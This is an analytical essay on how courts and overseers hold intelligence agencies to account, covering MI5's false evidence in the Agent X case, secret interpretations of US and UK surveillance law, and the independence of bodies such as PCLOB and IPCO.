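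The government argued that the false evidence had not determined whether the injunction was granted, and the judges agreed on that point. But the evidence had affected how much of the case the court heard in secret. It had also helped MI5 to keep refusing, in Beth's case, to confirm X's role. That case was partly about his use of the role against her.

### What Goldring found

The judges recommended a new investigation by IPCO. On 30 July the Tribunal agreed with their conclusions, according to the Prime Minister's statement in Parallel Parliament's *Provision of False Evidence by MI5* (2025). In September the Prime Minister directed the Commissioner to investigate, and Sir John Goldring, the Deputy Commissioner, led the work. IPCO told the Attorney General in its *Agent X Progress update* (2025) that his team had sought and reviewed a great many documents that the courts had not seen. The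 resulting report, published on 16 July 2026, is IPCO's, although some press coverage, including CTV News' *MI5 lied to courts about a neo-Nazi informer*, attributed it to the Tribunal.

Goldring rejected the innocent explanation. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) states that the key individual knew throughout what he had done and failed to report it. Others in MI5 also knew that he had departed from the policy, but let the false account stand. In the Centre for Women's Justice's *CWJ responds to inspectorate’s findings that MI5 ‘lied’ to courts*, Beth's lawyers say the report found that at least one senior officer lied repeatedly over several years and kept lying to investigators.

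Goldring also found that MI5 had not obtained proper authorisation for the disclosure, whereas the 2025 judgment had described Officer 2 as authorised. If Goldring is right, Jones's argument about motive is much weaker, because an officer who had disclosed a secret without proper approval had something to hide.

The lie lasted so long because of other failures. MI5's file on X contained evidence that should have prompted questions. When IPCO asked, MI5 relied on the mistaken answers it had given to the special advocates and the court. The lawyers never explained the duty of candour to the people whose information went into the witness statements, because they assumed everyone understood it. So Witness A could sign a statement he says he believed was true, while colleagues who knew better had no clear instruction to correct it.

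### No contempt proceedings

In English law, a person can be in contempt of court for making a false statement in a verified document, or causing someone else to make one, without honestly believing it. In 2025 the judges postponed the question of contempt over MI5's evidence until they had the results of a better investigation. On 3 November 2026 the High Court ruled that contempt proceedings against MI5, its Director General or any individual officer would not be in the public interest, according to The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026). The court left open a criminal case for misconduct in public office or perverting the course of justice, if the police think they have enough evidence.

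In *Spies and judges*, a legal column in Prospect magazine, Green criticises most of the court's reasons. The judges said that a fine would divert money from fighting terrorism, but Green argues that courts regularly fine charities and water companies, which could also spend the money better. The judges thought it unclear whether MI5 had its own legal identity, and Green replies that its Director General could answer for it, as chief constables do for police forces. He accepts that a court cannot simply adopt another investigator's findings, particularly when they are in dispute.

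That last reason is strong, but it meant that, after waiting more than a year for an investigation to establish the facts, the court could not punish anyone without establishing them again itself. Green doubts that prosecutors will act either, because they must apply their own public interest test.

Other consequences have been modest. Beth won a damages settlement, announced in Centre for Women's Justice's *Survivor of abuse by MI5 agent wins damages settlement*. Enikos' *Σκάνδαλο στην MI5* (2026), a Greek news report, mentions resignations and disciplinary proceedings, but it is weak evidence that anyone inside MI5 was disciplined. Cooper (2025), then Home Secretary, asked the Attorney General to review how MI5 prepares its evidence. After Goldring reported, the government said it planned to tighten oversight of MI5, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to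 courts* (2026). MI5's Director General has set up a change programme, which IPCO will monitor.

### Lies, carelessness and literal truth

Officials can mislead an overseer by lying, by failing to check, or by saying something true that leaves out what matters. The law treats these differently. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the US Supreme Court overturned the perjury conviction of a man who was asked about his own Swiss bank accounts and truthfully replied that his company had once had one. The Court thought the lawyer questioning him should have pressed further. That expectation is reasonable in an ordinary trial but not in a one-sided hearing, where the duty of candour also covers omissions.

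At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then US Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans". Clapper replied "No, sir", then "not wittingly". That June, Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Clapper first defended his answer, telling NBC that it was the "least untruthful" one he could give and that to him "collection" meant something like opening a library book and reading it. But later that month he wrote to the Senate Intelligence Committee that his answer was "clearly erroneous" because he had been thinking of a different programme.

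Clapper's two explanations are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that he understood the question and chose his words, and the second that he misunderstood it. His defenders point out that an honest "yes" would have disclosed a classified programme, though he could have offered to answer in private. Wyden already knew about the programme and had sent the question in advance, so Clapper misled mainly the public and any legislators who had not read the classified briefings. Secrecy rules kept Wyden from correcting him. Prosecutors never charged Clapper, and he stayed in office until January 2017.

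The Canadian candour rulings mostly concern omissions. From 2009 the Federal Court issued warrants that let CSIS intercept the communications of Canadians abroad from inside Canada, with help from the country's signals intelligence agency. CSIS then had allied foreign agencies intercept the same people's communications without telling the court. Justice Richard Mosley learned of this in 2013 from a hint in a public report by the signals agency's watchdog. He found that CSIS had deliberately kept the court "in the dark". The government lost its appeal in 2014, but the next year Parliament gave judges express power to authorise CSIS investigations abroad.

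In 2020 Justice Patrick Gleeson found that CSIS had again breached its duty of candour. It had supported warrant applications with information it had probably obtained illegally, for instance by paying people linked to terrorism, and had not told the judges. Gleeson blamed institutional failings at both CSIS and the Justice Department and called for an outside review, which NSIRA completed in 2022. This was the third such finding in seven years, counting the 2016 ruling on retained metadata, so public criticism by judges had not been enough to stop the breaches.

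Carelessness played a larger part in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The FISC approved four applications between October 2016 and June 2017. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general identified 17 significant errors and omissions in them. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had earlier been an approved contact of another US agency and had given it information about Russian intelligence officers. The inspector general found no evidence that the case agents had made the errors intentionally, but he received no satisfactory explanation for them. In one deliberate deception, Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, altered an email to say that Page was "not a source" for the other agency. He pleaded guilty and received 12 months' probation. The Justice Department conceded that the last two warrants were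 invalid.

The inspector general then audited 29 other applications to see whether the Page case was unusual. The FBI could not find the supporting file for four of them, and the auditors found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all of the other 25. After a fuller check, the government acknowledged 209 errors in the 29 applications but considered only four of them material. But the auditors were comparing what agents had written with the documents in the file, which is a poor way to find facts that agents left out, and such omissions were a large part of the problem in the Page case.

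| Case | Type of misleading statement | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Agent X | Lie by one officer, silence and poor checking by others | Damages settlement; no contempt proceedings |
| Clapper | False answer; intent disputed | Apology; no charge |
| CSIS, 2013 | Deliberate omission | Critical ruling, then a wider legal power |
| CSIS, 2020 | Omission through institutional failings | Critical ruling and outside review |
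| Carter Page | Errors and omissions; one altered email | One conviction; two warrants conceded to be invalid |

Only Clinesmith received a criminal penalty. His case was unusually easy to prove because both the original email and the altered version survived. No one was prosecuted in the cases that depended on an official's memory or involved a decision shared among many people.

### Making false evidence harder to give

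Carr and colleagues said that when an agency's corporate witness gives second-hand evidence, the witness should name the people it came from, in closed evidence if necessary, and say when they gave their accounts and how confident they were. Those people should read the relevant passage and confirm it, and the witness should say whether anyone has tested their accounts. The judges also thought MI5 should have seriously considered calling Officer 2 himself. They accepted that all this would mean more work.

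Naming the source would have helped in the Agent X case even though Officer 2 was willing to lie. The special advocates would have seen at once that everything rested on one man's memory, and he would have had to confirm a specific false sentence in writing. Colleagues who knew the truth might still have stayed silent, so lawyers should also explain the duty of candour to each contributor and ask whether anyone else knows something different.

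Personal certification is weaker on its own. Throughout the Page case, the FBI required an agent and a supervisor to vouch for the facts in each FISA application and to keep a document supporting each fact. Signing makes officials more careful only if they have to look for unfavourable facts as well as supporting ones, and a senior official who relies on assurances from several juniors may add very little.

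Preserved records would probably do more. Nobody enforced MI5's rule requiring notes of media contacts, and the recording that exposed the lie belonged to a journalist. Outsiders rarely hold such a record of surveillance. Agencies therefore need to keep original records where the people who made them cannot delete them, and to search them before answering an overseer. The judges in the Agent X case said that a party unsure whether it has departed from its policy must disclose any material suggesting that it has. This duty keeps the agency from settling the doubt in its own favour.

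Contempt is still worth having for provable lies, but after the November ruling British officials are unlikely to face it. Courts can respond more quickly by withholding what the agency wants. In March 2020 the FISC barred Justice Department and FBI staff under disciplinary or criminal review over their FISA work from preparing or presenting applications. A judge can also give unsupported evidence less weight, or refuse to hear a case in secret until the agency produces its records. None of this requires proof that anyone lied. If the underlying request was sound, these measures can mean losing real intelligence, so judges will be reluctant to use them when an agency says that lives are at risk.

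## Secret interpretations of surveillance law

Even if an agency tells a court the whole truth, the public may not know what the agency is allowed to do. This happens when a judge or minister accepts an interpretation of a public statute and the government classifies that interpretation.

In a 2011 letter to the Attorney General, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall used the term "secret law" for significant interpretations of public statutes that the government relies on but keeps from the public. Holan (2013) reproduced the letter in *In Context*. Suppose again that the NSA is reading the Istanbul broker's mail. Its choice of him and the technique it uses are secret facts. The rules on which analysts may open the mail are procedures, which may also be secret. Whether the statute lets an FBI agent look up the dealer in Ohio is a question of law, and if officials have answered it only in a classified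 document, the answer is secret law.

The line between law and procedure is not sharp. A procedure that determines whose messages an analyst may read can matter to people as much as a statute, so calling a rule a procedure doesn't settle whether it should stay secret.

### How "relevant" came to cover almost every call

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, let the FBI ask the FISC to order a business to hand over "any tangible things", including records. The government had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the things sought were relevant to an authorised investigation. In 2005 the Attorney General told a House committee that the FBI had used the power to obtain, for example, driver's licence, apartment-leasing and credit card records. The FISC relied on the same section to authorise the NSA's bulk phone-records programme, which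 collected records of substantially all the calls handled by the phone companies involved.

In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *BR 13-109 Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013), Judge Claire Eagan reasoned that Congress had not defined "relevant", so the word took its ordinary, broad meaning of having some bearing on the investigation. Terrorists use telephones, so the companies' files contain records of their calls, but analysts can't identify those records until they have the whole set and can trace contacts through it. If they waited until they had a suspect's number, most of the historical connections would be lost. Eagan concluded that collecting everything was necessary to find the records that mattered, and that this necessity made "the whole production" relevant.

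The argument depended mostly on its last step, which treated the entire collection as relevant because searching it might be useful. Relevance is normally a property of a particular record. Terrorists also use banks and visit doctors, so the same argument could seemingly cover bank and medical records. In the U.S. government's *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata Under Section 215* (2013), officials denied that it extended to all medical or library records. They argued that phone records are unusual because the links between them matter and only bulk analysis reveals those links. Phone records do differ from medical and library records in this way, but bank transfers also link people.

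The government had some precedents. Courts had upheld a demand for 15,000 patient files in a health fraud case, and another for records of a year's money transfers above $1,000 through a company's main agent in Kansas City. Congress had also removed an older requirement for specific facts tying the records to a foreign agent. But the government conceded that none of its precedents involved collection on this scale. No phone company had challenged an order, so the FISC had not heard anyone argue this point against the government.

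By August 2013, fourteen judges had renewed the programme 34 times. Eagan's opinion, written after Snowden's leaks, was the first to explain the programme's legal basis. The first application had relied heavily on a 2004 FISC opinion about a different collection programme. For seven years, a rule requiring the court to publish its opinions would therefore have produced no full explanation of how it interpreted Section 215.

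### Wyden's warning and the 2011 vote

On 26 May 2011 the Senate was about to extend Section 215 for four years. Wyden, who had read the classified interpretation as a member of the Intelligence Committee, told his colleagues that it was "almost as if there are two Patriot Acts" and that many of them had not read the one that mattered. He said Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned of the interpretation, but he could not say what it was (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made Public*, 2011). The Senate passed the extension that day by 72 votes to 23.

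Wyden also predicted that secret interpretations never stay secret, citing the CIA's domestic spying and the NSA's interception of telegrams, among other cases. This interpretation did become public, but his examples can't show that all of them do, because one that had stayed secret would not be on his list.

The public had some clues. *On the Bulk Collection of Tangible Things* (2014) points out that before 2013 the press had reported on bulk collection of phone records and people had sued over it. Wyden had warned in 2010 that "relevant" was broad enough to let the government collect information on large numbers of law-abiding people. But outsiders could not tell whether this was the official reading or a worst case. Justice Department officials added to the confusion by comparing Section 215 to a grand jury subpoena, the ordinary tool for getting documents in a criminal investigation.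 Wyden and Udall called the comparison highly misleading. The government's 2013 paper largely supports them, since it acknowledged that the precedents did not show that criminal investigators could routinely collect data in bulk like this.

The 2011 vote then became part of the government's legal case. American courts presume that when Congress re-enacts a statute unchanged, it knows and accepts how judges have interpreted that statute. Eagan applied this presumption to Section 215. She granted that it might often not hold when the interpretation is classified, but noted that the government had sent the intelligence committees a report on the programme for all members to read. She considered it unnecessary to ask how many of the 535 members had read it. In 2012 Wyden and Udall had written that most of their colleagues did not know what was in such documents, and that most members had no staff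 cleared to read them.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency in the executive branch, rejected the presumption in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). In a passage quoted by Techdirt, the Board wrote that applying it here would undermine the public's ability to know the law and hold representatives accountable. This seems right, because re-enactment is decent evidence of consent when anyone could have read the ruling and complained before the vote, and in 2011 voters could not read it.

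### What happened once the interpretation was public

Two trial judges soon disagreed about the programme. Judge Leon ruled against it in Washington, and 11 days later Judge Pauley found it lawful, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper*. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. The Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection* (2015) explains that the government had failed to show that bulk phone records were relevant to an authorised investigation. The court did not decide whether the programme was constitutional. It also did not order an immediate stop, because Section 215 would expire within weeks unless Congress acted.

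Once Congress could debate the interpretation openly, it replaced bulk collection with a narrower power in the USA Freedom Act of June 2015. The act let the government get a court order for certain call records and then for a second set based on the first. The ACLU, the civil liberties group that had brought the case, notes that the FISC let the NSA restart the old programme for a 180-day transition.

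### Section 94 in Britain

Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 allowed a British minister to give telecoms companies directions "of a general character" that appeared necessary for national security or foreign relations. The minister could also order a company to do a particular thing. Neither provision mentioned communications data, but GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, used section 94 directions to obtain it in bulk from 1998, and regularly from 2001. MI5 did so from 2005. The data covered the "who, when, where and how" of phone and internet use but not the content.

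Ministers gave these directions without involving a judge. The government had told Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee about them, but first acknowledged them publicly on 4 November 2015, when it presented a bill to replace the old powers. Secrecy about the law also left a gap in oversight. The Prime Minister did not ask the Interception of Communications Commissioner to supervise the directions until February 2015, and the Commissioner could not effectively begin until at least October that year.

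The campaign group Privacy International challenged the practice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2016), the Tribunal accepted the government's reading of section 94 under domestic law, as New Law Journal's *Human rights* (2016) reported. But it held that, until the government acknowledged the regime, the regime had breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention allows interference with private life only "in accordance with the law", and people must be able to find out what that law is. In *Privacy International v SSFCA & Ors* (2021), the Tribunal also found the section 94 scheme incompatible with EU law.

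The American appeals court ruled that the government had misread its statute, but the British Tribunal ruled that the government had read its statute correctly and had acted unlawfully by keeping its use of the statute secret. A British agency therefore has a legal reason to publish a surprising interpretation even if it is confident that the interpretation is right.

### The disputes of 2026

Wyden is now giving a similar warning about Section 702. In a March speech (Wyden, 2026, *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance, Protect Americans' Rights*), he said that he had asked successive administrations for years to declassify an example of secret law that directly affects Americans' privacy. In a letter of 13 April (Wyden, 2026), he told colleagues that several administrations had relied on the interpretation, and he left a classified explanation for House members to read. Sources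 told Mother Jones (*Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law*) that he was referring to a different classified opinion from the FISC opinion of 17 March, which some reporters had assumed he meant.

Goitein told the magazine that Wyden "does not cry wolf". Wyden's record is a good reason to believe that a surprising interpretation exists, but it is weaker evidence that the interpretation is wrong, because outsiders can't hear the government's argument or most of Wyden's.

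In another dispute, the secret interpretation is narrower than the public statute. The 2024 renewal of Section 702 expanded the government's power so that it can compel help from almost anyone with "access" to communications. Wyden says this could include a person who repairs a cable box or looks after a Wi-Fi router. The Biden administration promised to use the new definition only in narrow circumstances, which it kept secret. Wyden points out that the promise does not bind the Trump administration. The public would have no way of knowing if officials had already abandoned it. Congress could write the limit into the statute, although officials might object that a precise definition would reveal which companies they want to use.

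The fight over the March opinion, which reportedly concerns tools for filtering collected messages, is about whether to publish it. On 30 April, Wyden agreed to a 45-day extension of Section 702 in exchange for a letter from Cotton and Warner asking for the opinion's release. The letter said only that the senators "expect" declassification, although Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reported that the deal would guarantee it. According to The American Prospect (2026), Cotton had objected to a version of the extension that included the demand, so officials remained free to decline.

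They missed the senators' date of 15 May. In June Wyden (2026) again had to direct senators to a classified letter, this time one describing the court's findings. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that on 13 September the government also missed the legal deadline for releasing significant FISC opinions, 180 days after the court issues them. *Senators* (2026), an article on the website VPNLab, reports that Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff then asked to be given, by 6 November, an explanation and the names of the officials responsible. EPIC filed its lawsuit on 24 November, after ODNI did not answer its October Freedom of Information Act request.

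### Can the law be public while operations stay secret?

The government's main objection to publishing its interpretations is that adversaries would learn exactly what the agencies may do. Wyden and Udall replied that this reasoning would justify hiding every surveillance statute. They wrote that keeping FISA itself secret from the KGB would have been useful in 1978. Their reply is good but incomplete, because an interpretation that officials devised for a single technique can reveal far more than a general statute.

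The British case shows that courts can often separate the legal question from the secret facts. The Tribunal heard the legal arguments in public, on facts that the parties had agreed or the judges assumed. It also received closed evidence, but wrote that this played no part in its judgment. The judges could decide whether section 94 covered bulk data without naming the companies that supplied it. The agencies also kept the capability, because the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 provided a new regime for it.

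Section 215 is a harder case, because announcing that "relevant" covered all phone records would in effect have revealed the programme. Wyden and Udall tried to solve this in 2011 with an amendment requiring the Attorney General to publish the legal interpretation without describing any particular programme. He might have written that a whole body of records counts as relevant when searching all of it is the only practical way to find the few that matter. Voters could have judged that rule without hearing about the NSA or telephones. A careful terrorist might have guessed that the rule was being applied to phone records, but he would probably have been wary of telephones already.

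Predictions of harm also need checking. In April 2013 the government told a federal judge that releasing a FISC opinion about illegal surveillance could do "exceptionally grave and serious damage" (*Surveillance Court's Opinions Must Remain Secret, Feds Say*, pogowasright.org, 2013). That August it published the ruling with redactions. This suggests that officials had not tried very hard to find a version they could release, though it does not prove that the April warning was false, because Snowden's leaks had revealed a good deal in between.

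### Making the government publish

Voluntary publication has a poor record. In August 2009 the Justice Department and ODNI announced a regular process for releasing significant FISC opinions, but two and a half years later they had released none. Litigants have also struggled to obtain opinions. Mother Jones' *Justice Department Fights Release of Secret Court Opinion Finding Unconstitutional Surveillance* (2013) described how the FISC told the ACLU in 2007 to seek an opinion through the Justice Department and the ordinary courts, but the department told EFF in 2013 to go to the FISC.

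A duty to publish would work better if it covered every official interpretation that the government acts on, as the 2011 amendment did, and not just court opinions. For years there was no full court opinion on Section 215 to publish, and there was no court ruling on section 94. The government says the executive branch must decide what to withhold to protect its sources and methods. Wyden and Udall accepted that such secrets need protection, but argued that intelligence officials, who specialize in collecting information, should not also decide how much of the law the public may know. The FISC could rule on disputed redactions after hearing an amicus argue for release.

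When redaction would make a document unreadable, the obvious substitute is an unclassified summary, which current US law already allows. But the comparison with grand jury subpoenas was also a kind of official summary, and it was misleading. The court should check each summary against the original and require it to specify whose data the government may obtain and under what conditions.

The strictest proposal is for an interpretation to expire if the government has not published it by a fixed date. Agencies currently lose very little by delaying. The March opinion is overdue for publication, yet the surveillance it approved can continue until March 2027. Expiry would give agencies a reason to publish sooner, but it could also end a valuable operation that no summary could adequately disguise. A judge would therefore need the power to grant short extensions. Expiry should apply only to interpretations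 that widen the government's powers. If rulings against an agency also expired, the agency could escape them by keeping them secret.

Congress would also have to draft the transition rules carefully. The business-records power in Section 215 expired more than six years ago, but Wyden says the government has used a loophole to keep collecting records under it, and that this collection more than quadrupled in the past year.

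## Capture of overseers and the rules meant to keep them independent

An overseer may know what an agency is doing and what the law allows, and still not object. Often this is because the agency has done nothing wrong, but it can also be a sign of capture. Capture needn't involve bribes or threats. An overseer who has come to share the agency's outlook may sincerely believe she is being fair.

### How capture could happen

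People who review secret surveillance need security clearances and somewhere to read the files, and the government usually supplies both. Overseers who fear losing this access are likely to soften their criticism, and the government is likely to refuse access mainly to inquiries that threaten the agency. In 2006 an ethics office in the US Justice Department tried to investigate the department's lawyers over their role in the NSA's warrantless wiretapping. President Bush refused its investigators clearances, so the office had to close the inquiry and could not reopen it until a new Attorney General took over the following year.

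During the Senate Intelligence Committee's inquiry into the CIA's interrogation of prisoners, committee staff had to work in a CIA building on a CIA network. The agency removed hundreds of documents it had already given them, and in 2014 CIA officers searched the staff's own part of the network. The committee still published a scathing summary that December. An agency that controls access can obstruct an inquiry, but obstruction may make the investigators more hostile.

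Overseers also depend on the agencies for information about threats. Officials can describe an attack that a programme helped to stop, but nobody briefs a committee on what would have happened without the programme. If these briefings shape opinion, we would expect overseers to become more supportive once the briefings begin, and sometimes to change their minds when someone checks the claims.

Michael Glennon, a law professor at Tufts University, took this idea much further in *National Security and Double Government* (2014). He argued that several hundred senior officials in the security agencies make most national security policy, while the president, Congress and the courts largely go along with it. His theory is hard to test because other explanations fit the same behaviour. It would explain why President Obama kept many surveillance policies that he had criticised as a senator, but Obama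 might also have learned that some of them worked, or feared being blamed for an attack.

There is better evidence that checking the agencies' claims matters. In 2013 officials credited two NSA programmes, one of them the bulk collection of phone records, with helping to disrupt more than 50 terrorist plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) examined the classified files on the phone records. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation's outcome.

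Overseers may also be biased by their career hopes. George Tenet was staff director of the Senate Intelligence Committee before he became head of the CIA, and Porter Goss was a CIA officer, then chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, then the CIA's director. If the prospect of such jobs influences overseers, I would expect those who hope to work for an agency to treat it most gently. I know of no study that has tested this well.

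Banning former agency staff would also exclude people who know which systems to ask about and which answers sound wrong. A mix of backgrounds seems more sensible. PCLOB's staff includes lawyers, analysts and technologists, and Williams, a Republican member of the board, told a conference in February 2025 that most of them had experience in fields such as national security and privacy.

Finally, secrecy keeps overseers from getting public credit for their criticism. A legislator who exposes waste in a farm programme can tell voters about it, but one who finds an unlawful search in a classified file usually can't. Legislators therefore have less reason to work on intelligence than on other subjects, except after a public scandal. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, found in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that the congressional intelligence committees held fewer hearings than committees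 on subjects such as banking and the armed forces. She also found few interest groups that might reward members for overseeing intelligence.

Loch Johnson, a scholar who had worked for the Senate's Church Committee in the 1970s, wrote that Congress pays fitful attention to the agencies until the shock of a scandal leads to an intense investigation, and then its interest fades. He also described four roles that legislators adopt. "Ostriches" would rather not know what the agencies do, "cheerleaders" defend them, "lemon-suckers" find fault with everything, and "guardians" support them but criticise them when necessary.

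Johnson's example of an ostrich was Senator Barry Goldwater, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee in the early 1980s. Yet in 1984 Goldwater wrote the CIA's director a furious letter because the agency had mined Nicaragua's harbours without properly informing him. The roles are useful descriptions, but they don't explain why a legislator adopts one or gives it up.

European evidence comes largely from interviews. For a 2017 study of seven countries, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed more than 70 people, including many overseers, who often mentioned shortages of resources and technical expertise. Interviews work well for finding practical obstacles like these but not for detecting capture, since a captured overseer would probably describe himself as independent.

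### Capture or informed agreement?

The Church Committee is the best-known example of overseers who were not captured. In 1975 and 1976 it exposed the NSA's collection of international telegrams and the FBI's campaigns against domestic political groups, and its findings led to FISA. But the committee fits Zegart's theory quite well, because its members could expect a good deal of credit for their work. The press had already revealed illegal domestic spying by the CIA, the committee held some of its hearings in public, and its chairman, Frank Church, ran for president in 1976.

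The FISC's critical rulings of 2009, 2011 and 2017 are harder to explain in this way. The judges criticised the government in secret, after relying mainly on its own account of the facts, and could not count on the public ever reading their rulings. But they had secure jobs. The Chief Justice chooses FISC judges from sitting federal judges, who hold office for life, and they serve a single term of up to seven years. The agencies can therefore do little to help or harm their careers.

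Critics of the court often point out that it rejected only 11 of nearly 34,000 surveillance applications between 1979 and 2012. Judge Reggie Walton replied in 2013 that these figures ignored the changes the court obtained before approval. In one three-month period that year, 24.4 per cent of applications underwent substantive changes.

Approval rates would be a poor measure of capture even without such changes. Suppose government lawyers screen their applications well, so that only 20 in every 1,000 have a serious flaw. A diligent judge who catches 18 of these approves 98.2 per cent of applications, and a captured judge who catches two approves 99.8 per cent. The rates differ by only 1.6 percentage points, although the diligent judge catches nine times as many flawed applications.

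A better test of independence is whether an overseer distinguishes between programmes. In 2014 PCLOB's majority called for an end to the bulk collection of phone records. That same year the board supported the core of Section 702 and unanimously judged that the programme would be a relatively poor tool for suppressing dissent. A captured or reflexively hostile board would probably have judged both programmes the same way.

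The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board split 3–2 over its 2023 report on Section 702. Sharon Bradford Franklin, its chair at the time, discussed the split with The Record. The three Democrats wanted the FBI to need approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to access Americans' communications, and the two Republicans disagreed. All five had access to the same classified material, so access alone can't explain their views. Their prior beliefs evidently mattered too, so it is important who chooses the members.

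### The rules that protect independence

A president or prime minister who directs the agencies may prefer a lenient overseer. Most countries therefore give others, such as judges, opposition leaders or a second chamber, a say in appointments. Requiring a balance of parties on the oversight body also makes it likely that at least one member will be willing to dissent.

Long terms let overseers learn the subject and outlast the politician who chose them. Renewable terms are riskier, because an overseer who wants to keep the job has to please whoever renews it. The House of Representatives limits how long members may serve on its Intelligence Committee, partly so that they do not grow too close to the agencies. Zegart objects that the limit forces members off just as they are becoming competent.

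The grounds for removal matter even if nobody is ever dismissed, because an overseer who can lose her post for an awkward finding may decide not to make it. Control of an overseer's money and staff allows less visible pressure. In its annual report for 2022–23, the British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee complained that the Cabinet Office, parts of which it oversees, controlled its staff and resources. IPCO similarly gets its resources through the Home Office, whose minister signs MI5's warrants.

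A legal right of access does not guarantee quick or complete access. Canada's NSIRA has complained in its annual reports that it could not independently verify what the country's signals intelligence agency gave it. In Germany, the government refused to show a parliamentary inquiry the search terms that the NSA had supplied to German intelligence, arguing that disclosure would break a promise to the United States. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the refusal in 2016. In 2020 the court required lawmakers to ensure that such promises would not obstruct the independent body overseeing foreign surveillance.

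Governments can also delay criticism if they control publication. The British committee sent its report on Russian interference to the Prime Minister in October 2019, but he did not clear it before the general election that December. It was published in July 2020.

The European Court of Human Rights has no fixed list of these protections. Its judgments bind Britain and Germany but not the United States or Canada. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), the court accepted overseers who were not judges, as long as they were independent of the agencies and had enough power for effective and continuous control. It set out its approach in more detail in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). The table applies that approach to one overseer in each of the four countries.

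| Protection | US: PCLOB | UK: Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Germany: judges of the Independent Control Council | Canada: NSIRA | European Court's approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President, with Senate consent; at most three of five members from one party | Prime Minister, on the recommendation of senior judges and the Lord Chancellor | A parliamentary panel elects experienced federal judges | Government, after consulting leaders in both houses of Parliament | Appointment must not undermine independence |
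| Term | Six years, renewable | Three years, renewable | Twelve years | Up to five years, renewable once | No fixed minimum |
| Removal | Statute states no grounds | Vote of both Houses, except in cases such as imprisonment | Protection similar to a judge's | For cause | Considers members' legal status |
| Money and staff | Own staff; Congress votes the money | Home Office provides both | Own budget and staff | Own secretariat; Parliament votes the money | Powers and competence must be sufficient |
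| Access | Agency records, but no subpoena power | Documents, systems and assistance | Files, premises and systems | Everything except cabinet secrets | All relevant documents, including secret ones |
| Publication | Publishes its own unclassified reports | Prime Minister publishes the annual report and may omit sensitive passages | Reports to a parliamentary panel that meets in secret | Prime Minister must put the annual report before Parliament | Work must be open to public scrutiny |

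Germany gives its overseers the strongest formal protection from pressure, but the public learns relatively little of what they find. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), by contrast, can publish its own reports, but its members have no explicit protection from dismissal.

### How the US privacy board lost its quorum

Congress created PCLOB in 2004 and placed it inside the Executive Office of the President, where its members served at the president's pleasure. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) recounts that in 2007 the White House made more than 200 changes to a report by the board and cut a passage about anti-terrorism programmes that might intrude on civil liberties. Lanny Davis, a board member, resigned and told Congress that independent oversight was impossible while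 the White House treated the board as part of its own staff.

That August, Congress made the board an independent agency within the executive branch. It introduced six-year terms, required Senate approval for every member and deleted the sentence about serving at the president's pleasure. But it did not add a rule that the president needed a reason to dismiss a member. It also refused to give the board subpoena power, so the board has to ask the Attorney General to issue subpoenas, which can go only to people outside the executive branch.

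On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed the board's three Democrats and asked them to resign within two days. The White House then dismissed Franklin, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten without giving a reason. That left only Beth Williams, the Republican, on a board that needs three members for a quorum.

LeBlanc and Felten sued, alleging that the dismissals were meant to deny the board a quorum and "starve Congress of the information it needs to legislate", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The case went to Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's alert list when he sat on the FISC. In May 2025 he ruled the dismissals unlawful and ordered the board to treat both men as members. He accepted that the statute did not expressly restrict removal,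 but thought the board's structure and purpose implied a restriction. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes him as writing that members would otherwise be "beholden to the very authority" they oversaw.

An appeals court suspended his order on 1 July. In the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three judges reasoned that Congress must use very clear language to limit the president's power to remove officials. Courts have occasionally inferred a limit for bodies that decide cases, but the board only analyses and advises. The judges also did not accept the loss of a quorum as a reason to keep the members in place, because the Supreme Court had recently rejected a similar argument about other agencies.

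In October the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over the dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president on 29 June 2026. It held that Congress could not restrict the dismissal of FTC commissioners to specified causes, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed such restrictions.

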